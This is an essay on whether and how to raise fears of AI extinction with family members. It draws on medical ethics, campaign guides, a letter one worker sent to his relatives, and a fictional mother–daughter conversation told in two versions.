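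Sometimes the speaker has a duty to say that much. In *The right not to know and the obligation to know*, Davies (2020) imagines a man, Joe, who learns he is infertile. His wife wants children, but Joe doesn't want to pay for fertility treatment, so he hides the diagnosis and persuades her to keep trying. Davies thinks Joe is obliged to tell her. A man who has decided against children because of AI, but keeps telling his wife "maybe next year", is doing something similar. She is losing time in which she could argue with him or leave him. He ought to tell her, even if she will think his reason absurd.

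The main reason to keep quiet is that the listener may end up frightened and unable to do anything about it. An 85-year-old grandmother can do little about the risk, and the subject may only spoil some of the time she has left, although she may be untroubled by it, having lived through the Cuban missile crisis. Raising the fear with someone who is depressed, newly bereaved or prone to anxiety takes more care, but a depressed brother who asks about it directly should still get an honest answer, probably a short one.

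### A right not to know

Some people would rather not hear about such fears. Philosophers have long argued about whether patients have a right not to know what doctors could tell them, especially about their genes. *The relative importance of undesirable truths* (Bortolotti, 2012) describes a father and son, Francis and George, who may both have inherited the gene for Huntington's disease, which is incurable and eventually damages the mind. George wants a test and Francis would rather not know, but if George has the gene then Francis has it too, and George would find that hard to hide.

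People who defend Francis's choice usually say that bad news about an incurable condition may only cause misery, or that he should be free to run his own life. Critics reply that nobody can run their life properly without the facts. The philosophers John Harris and Kirsty Keywood argue that people who don't know they have five years left, rather than 25, will get many of their priorities wrong. Bortolotti answers that people make sensible plans all the time without knowing when they will die, and that Francis's plans would still be his own even though they might go badly.

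Someone who fears AI may feel about a relative as Harris and Keywood do about a sister who may have the Huntington's gene and is planning for the next 25 years. But a test can show whether the sister has the gene, whereas a p(doom) is a guess that other experts dispute. It is more like an abnormality found by accident in a medical test, which may mean nothing. *Incidental findings of uncertain significance* points out that such a result isn't really knowledge, but that people may still restrict their lives because of it, like someone who gives up hiking because their genome is "not so strong".

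Medical rules on disclosure often depend on whether the information would help. Under the European convention on biomedicine, quoted in *The best interests of the child and the return of results*, doctors must respect a patient's wish not to be informed, with exceptions, for example when the patient could take preventive measures. In Australia, according to *Clinicians’ discretion to contact patients’ at‐risk relatives about their genetic risk*, doctors may use their discretion to warn relatives only if the risk is serious and the warning could reduce it. Extinction is serious, but warning one father about it will barely change his chance of survival. By these medical standards, his daughter should probably respect his wish not to hear about it.

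Davies thinks people hold the right not to know only against medical professionals, so it needn't be wrong for a father to tell his child about a gene in the family. He also thinks patients can have an obligation to know if their ignorance would burden others unreasonably. By the same reasoning, a husband can't refuse to hear why his wife wants to move their savings. Dive, in *From a Right to a Preference*, argues that the right not to know is better understood as a preference, which seems to better describe what relatives owe each other. In a Dutch survey described in *An Examination of the Ethical and Legal Limits in Implementing “Traceback Testing”*, most of the patients and health professionals who responded thought family members had a right to know about genetic risks.

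It is hard to ask someone whether they want bad news without giving some of it away. Davies notices this problem in medicine, where a doctor's advice can reveal the diagnosis. The problem is smaller with AI because most adults have probably seen the headlines by now. A son can ask whether his mother feels like talking about AI without telling her anything new, and if she says no, she may already know roughly what he would have said.

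### Advice from campaigners

People who decide to speak can find plenty of advice, but much of it comes from organisations that want to win over the public. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* recommends starting with shared values, such as wanting new technology to work properly. It replaces jargon with ordinary words, so "AI alignment" becomes "keeping AIs under human control". It also advises speakers to mention real incidents, such as deepfake frauds that tricked executives, to explain how they came to worry, and to admit that they don't have all the answers.

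*Talking to friends and the public*, by ControlAI, another campaign group, gives much the same advice. It suggests starting with something the listener already cares about, moving on to what AI can do today and the problems it is causing, and only then discussing the larger risks.

Neither guide cites any studies for its advice. Some of it is still sensible, because a father who has never heard of alignment can't have an opinion about it. But speakers should check the guides' facts before repeating them. For example, the Center for AI Safety tries to give listeners hope by mentioning that the US AI Safety Institute tests major models before release. The government dropped "Safety" from the institute's name in 2025, and a relative who looks it up may wonder whether the speaker's other information is also out of date.

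*From Catastrophic to Concrete* goes further and argues that telling people directly about existential risk may not work as a strategy. That may be good advice for a campaign, but someone who lies awake fearing extinction won't feel less alone after talking about deepfakes instead.

Persuading relatives can also conflict with caring for them. Both guides tell speakers to listen first, and the Center for AI Safety explains that the listener's own worries can be "natural entry points". For example, someone who fears unemployment may underneath fear losing control of their life, and the speaker can move from that to humanity losing control of AI. But suppose a woman tells her brother that she is afraid of losing her payroll job, and within a minute he is talking about superintelligence. He has used her fear to bring up his own, and if she came to him about the job, he should stay on that subject.

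ControlAI advises speakers who meet a sceptic to "appear calm and reasonable", acknowledge the point, and return to the main message. In its example, the speaker tells a listener who doubts the risk that they understand, then brings up what the heads of AI companies have said, without asking why the listener doubts it. The guide includes worrying quotations from Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but none from Yann LeCun. People expect a campaigner to be selective, but they may feel tricked when their daughter is. Appearing calm is also a problem if a wife is terrified, because it hides her fear from her husband when that is what he most needs to know.

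PauseAI suggests making the danger more personal for people who don't think the end of the world is a big deal, by reminding them that their friends and family would die. This might persuade a grandmother, but it would also mean deliberately making her picture her grandchildren dead, and it is hard to see how that would benefit her.

One forum member recommends taking a real interest in what the other person knows about, waiting to be asked about one's own interests, and then giving a short, well-tested pitch. The pitch avoids the word "AI" so that the listener won't think of science fiction. This approach apparently works well on new acquaintances, but a sibling would probably wonder why the speaker was talking that way.

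Campaigners fail if they don't convince the listener, but a daughter can have a good talk with her father about AI extinction without convincing him. Convincing him could also leave him too worried to sleep.

### The Passover letter

George Rosenfeld also wanted to persuade the family and friends he wrote to after Passover, but his letter was gentler. He begins with his job and admits that the ideas sound like science fiction. He first mentions that all humans might die in a bracketed remark, straight after raising the possibility of "unprecedented human flourishing". He shares his doubts, including whether it would be good for people to read the letter, before he makes his case.

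He then explains why AI could matter so much, starting with jobs and scientific progress. He concedes points that a sceptical relative might raise, that AI hadn't transformed the world and that he didn't yet find it very useful for his own work. But he thinks the trend matters more. Between 2019 and 2025, the length of software tasks that AI could complete, measured by how long they take human experts, doubled about every seven months, and more recently perhaps every four.

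Rosenfeld describes the dangers in detail only in the second half. He starts with people using AI to cause a pandemic, moves on to a few people seizing power, and ends with AI takeover, which he calls the most sci-fi of the risks. He then describes what could go well, including cures for diseases and less poverty. A relative who stopped reading early would know that he was worried and lonely, but would have seen extinction mentioned only in passing.

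He doesn't give his own p(doom). He mentions in a footnote that LeCun disagrees with the other two "godfathers of AI", and his reading list includes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with a warning that he finds it overconfident. His tone is mostly mild, with a few small jokes, though he also writes that "the clock is ticking" and that the world is asleep at the wheel.

He doesn't ask for much. His suggestions are only for people who are persuaded, or at least intrigued, and one is to form their own views. For readers who already know about AI risk, Coefficient Giving added a separate list that suggests changing careers or donating money. An aunt might have found that list a lot to take in.

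He doesn't say in the letter what he would like from his family in return, so if he was hoping for a phone call, they would have had to guess. The letter is also long, and its figures dated quickly. He put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $9 billion, and about six weeks later Coefficient Giving noted that it had reportedly reached $45 billion. The sentences about loneliness hadn't dated, and a shorter letter could consist mostly of those.

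People can put a letter down and answer it when they like, which is hard to do at dinner, but the writer can't see whether they are upset. It would also be harder to write a letter like this for a whole circle of friends at once. *How I'm telling my friends about AI Safety*, a draft Facebook post, has the heading "Why AI might kill us all" and compares AI to a lightsaber. Its jokes lead up to a scenario in which everyone is paralysed but conscious for five billion years. Some friends would find this funnier and easier to read than Rosenfeld's letter, but others would come across it in their feed with no warning.

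One person who read about Rosenfeld's letter online could relate to it and wrote that they had recently ruined Greek Easter, without explaining what happened or whether the rest of the family agreed. The commenter thought people should cry when they hear that AI is improving, but wrote that they instead talk as if it were happening on another planet. Anyone who expects tears will be disappointed by most families, and may be tempted to keep pressing relatives until one of them cries.

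### Starting, continuing and stopping

Nobody seems to have tested how best to raise a fear of AI extinction with a relative. The advice below relies on common sense and research on other subjects, and some of it is better supported than the rest.

It is better to ask first, in a way that makes it easy to say no, such as "I've been worrying about AI. Could I tell you about it some time?" People who feel pushed tend to resist. Research on this tendency, called reactance, supports asking first only indirectly.

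It is better to raise the fear when the other person can leave. A long car journey is a bad time, and so is bedtime. In *How to talk AI around the Thanksgiving table*, Roose and Newton (2026) discussed how to have a productive, fact-based conversation if AI comes up at the family gathering. That seems a reasonable aim for a talk about chatbots or data centres, but extinction is a heavy subject for a large family meal, where a young child may be present. This advice is only common sense, though, and the surveys of Thanksgiving dinners found no good evidence that talking about politics spoiled them.

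It helps if the speaker says whether they want comfort, agreement or action. Otherwise the listener will probably assume they want comfort, as Häggström's friends did. Researchers haven't shown that saying so solves the problem, but it takes little effort to try. A speaker who doesn't know what they want can say that too.

To be accurate, speakers should also say how sure they are and that experts disagree. If they give a probability of extinction, they should also say what it implies about survival, as in "I think there's a 10% chance, so I think we'll probably be fine." It isn't clear whether this makes listeners any calmer.

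Suggesting an action is harder to get right. The climate studies had mixed results, and children who looked for ways to help sometimes felt worse. One forum member, whose approach had worked in conversation, recommends separating the request from the argument, because people resist a belief if accepting it means changing their lives. So a speaker might mention that some people write to their representatives, without asking the relative to do the same.

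"What do you think I'm getting wrong?" is a good question if the speaker wants to hear the answer. A reader of Häggström's post asked why other people should be willing to change their beliefs if the speaker isn't. Another objected that beliefs should follow the evidence, not politeness. That is true, but the listener may have evidence or spot a weak argument. Here too, the research on reactance offers only indirect support.

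Stopping when the other person asks is the best-supported approach. The support comes from research on the demand–withdraw pattern, in which one person presses and the other pulls away, though this research doesn't prove that pressing causes harm. Shared decisions are a partial exception. A couple still has to discuss the pension even if the husband never wants to hear about superintelligence again, but they can do that without mentioning it.

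A few days later, the speaker should ask how the listener is, rather than whether they have watched the video. Someone who seemed calm on Sunday may have been up reading every night since. This advice is also common sense. One question is probably enough, because more could lead to co-rumination.

### One conversation in two versions

In this fictional example, Anna, 34, has been reading about AI at night and sleeping badly. She is staying with her mother, Ruth, who is waiting for a scan result.

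In the first version, Anna and Ruth are doing the dishes when Ruth mentions booking a cottage for the summer after next. "If we're all still here," says Anna. Ruth asks what she means, and Anna says that the people building AI think it could kill everybody by 2030. Ruth says people said the same about the millennium bug. Anna says that was completely different, and tells her about Hinton, Bengio and the man who resigned from Anthropic. Ruth asks whether she is sleeping. "This isn't about my sleep," says Anna. "You never take anything seriously." Ruth says she is taking Thursday's scan result quite seriously, thank you, and goes upstairs. On Wednesday Anna sends her a two-hour video.

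Anna exaggerated, because many people who build AI don't think this. The bigger problem is that she wanted her mother to know she was frightened but never said so.

In the second version, Anna lets the remark about the cottage go. Later she says, "I've been worrying about AI, and it's why I've been a bit odd this week. Can I tell you about it, or would you rather wait until after Thursday?" Ruth would rather wait, but she asks whether Anna is all right. Anna says, "Mostly. I'm not sleeping well. I just wanted you to know why," and they watch television.

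The scan is clear, and on Saturday Ruth brings up AI while they are out walking. Anna says that some experts think it could kill everyone and others think that's nonsense. She says it probably won't happen, but she can't stop thinking about it, and she doesn't need Ruth to do anything. Ruth says it sounds like the millennium bug. Anna hopes so, and mentions that programmers spent years fixing that one, which Ruth didn't know. Ruth still finds it far-fetched and tells her to stop reading in bed, which slightly annoys Anna because it's good advice. The next week Anna phones to ask whether the talk bothered Ruth. Ruth says it did a bit, the first night, and they go on to book the cottage.

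Anna was lucky that the scan was clear and that Ruth brought the subject up again. If Ruth hadn't, Anna could have asked once more and then dropped the subject if Ruth still didn't want to talk about it.

### Listening without sharing the fear

A relative who thinks the danger is tiny can honestly say, "I don't think that will happen, but I can see it's making you miserable." Some people will be grateful for this. Others, like Häggström, will be annoyed that the listener is only interested in their feelings. Asking "Do you want me to argue with you, or just listen?" may show which response the person wants.

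It is also worth asking the worried person how AI would cause extinction and what would make them less worried. One commenter on Häggström's post argued that anybody can seriously consider an idea for 30 seconds or 30 minutes without coming to believe it. Another thought this was too much to expect in every case, and nobody could manage it every evening. But a listener who has seriously considered the idea once is less likely to sound condescending when they disagree.

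A listener who wants to offer hope can start from something the speaker already believes. "You said yourself that we'll probably be fine" sounds less dismissive than "They'll sort it out". If the speaker jokes about doom, the listener can joke back, but shouldn't repeat the joke to the rest of the family for a laugh.

Listeners may end the conversation when they have had enough. Fortune (2024) passes on advice for getting out of a tense family conversation, such as saying you have to make a phone call or are going for a walk. The phone call might work with a cousin one sees once a year, but a wife will soon see through it. It is better for the listener to say "I can't talk about this any more tonight. Can we do it on Sunday?" and then to bring it up on Sunday. If the listener never does, the speaker has a good reason to start pressing again.

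The listener may also become frightened. They can say so, but it may be better to talk it over with somebody else, since the person who frightened them may not be much comfort.

If the speaker has hardly slept for weeks, or has stopped working or seeing friends, a relative can suggest a doctor without mentioning AI. "You've barely slept this month" is less likely to start an argument about AI than "You need help because you believe this." Someone who talks about suicide needs help the same day. Relatives should find out more if a single group seems to control the speaker's home, money and friendships. If the speaker is about to give up a job or spend their savings, a relative can reasonably ask them to wait a month and talk again, which doesn't require them to change their mind about AI.
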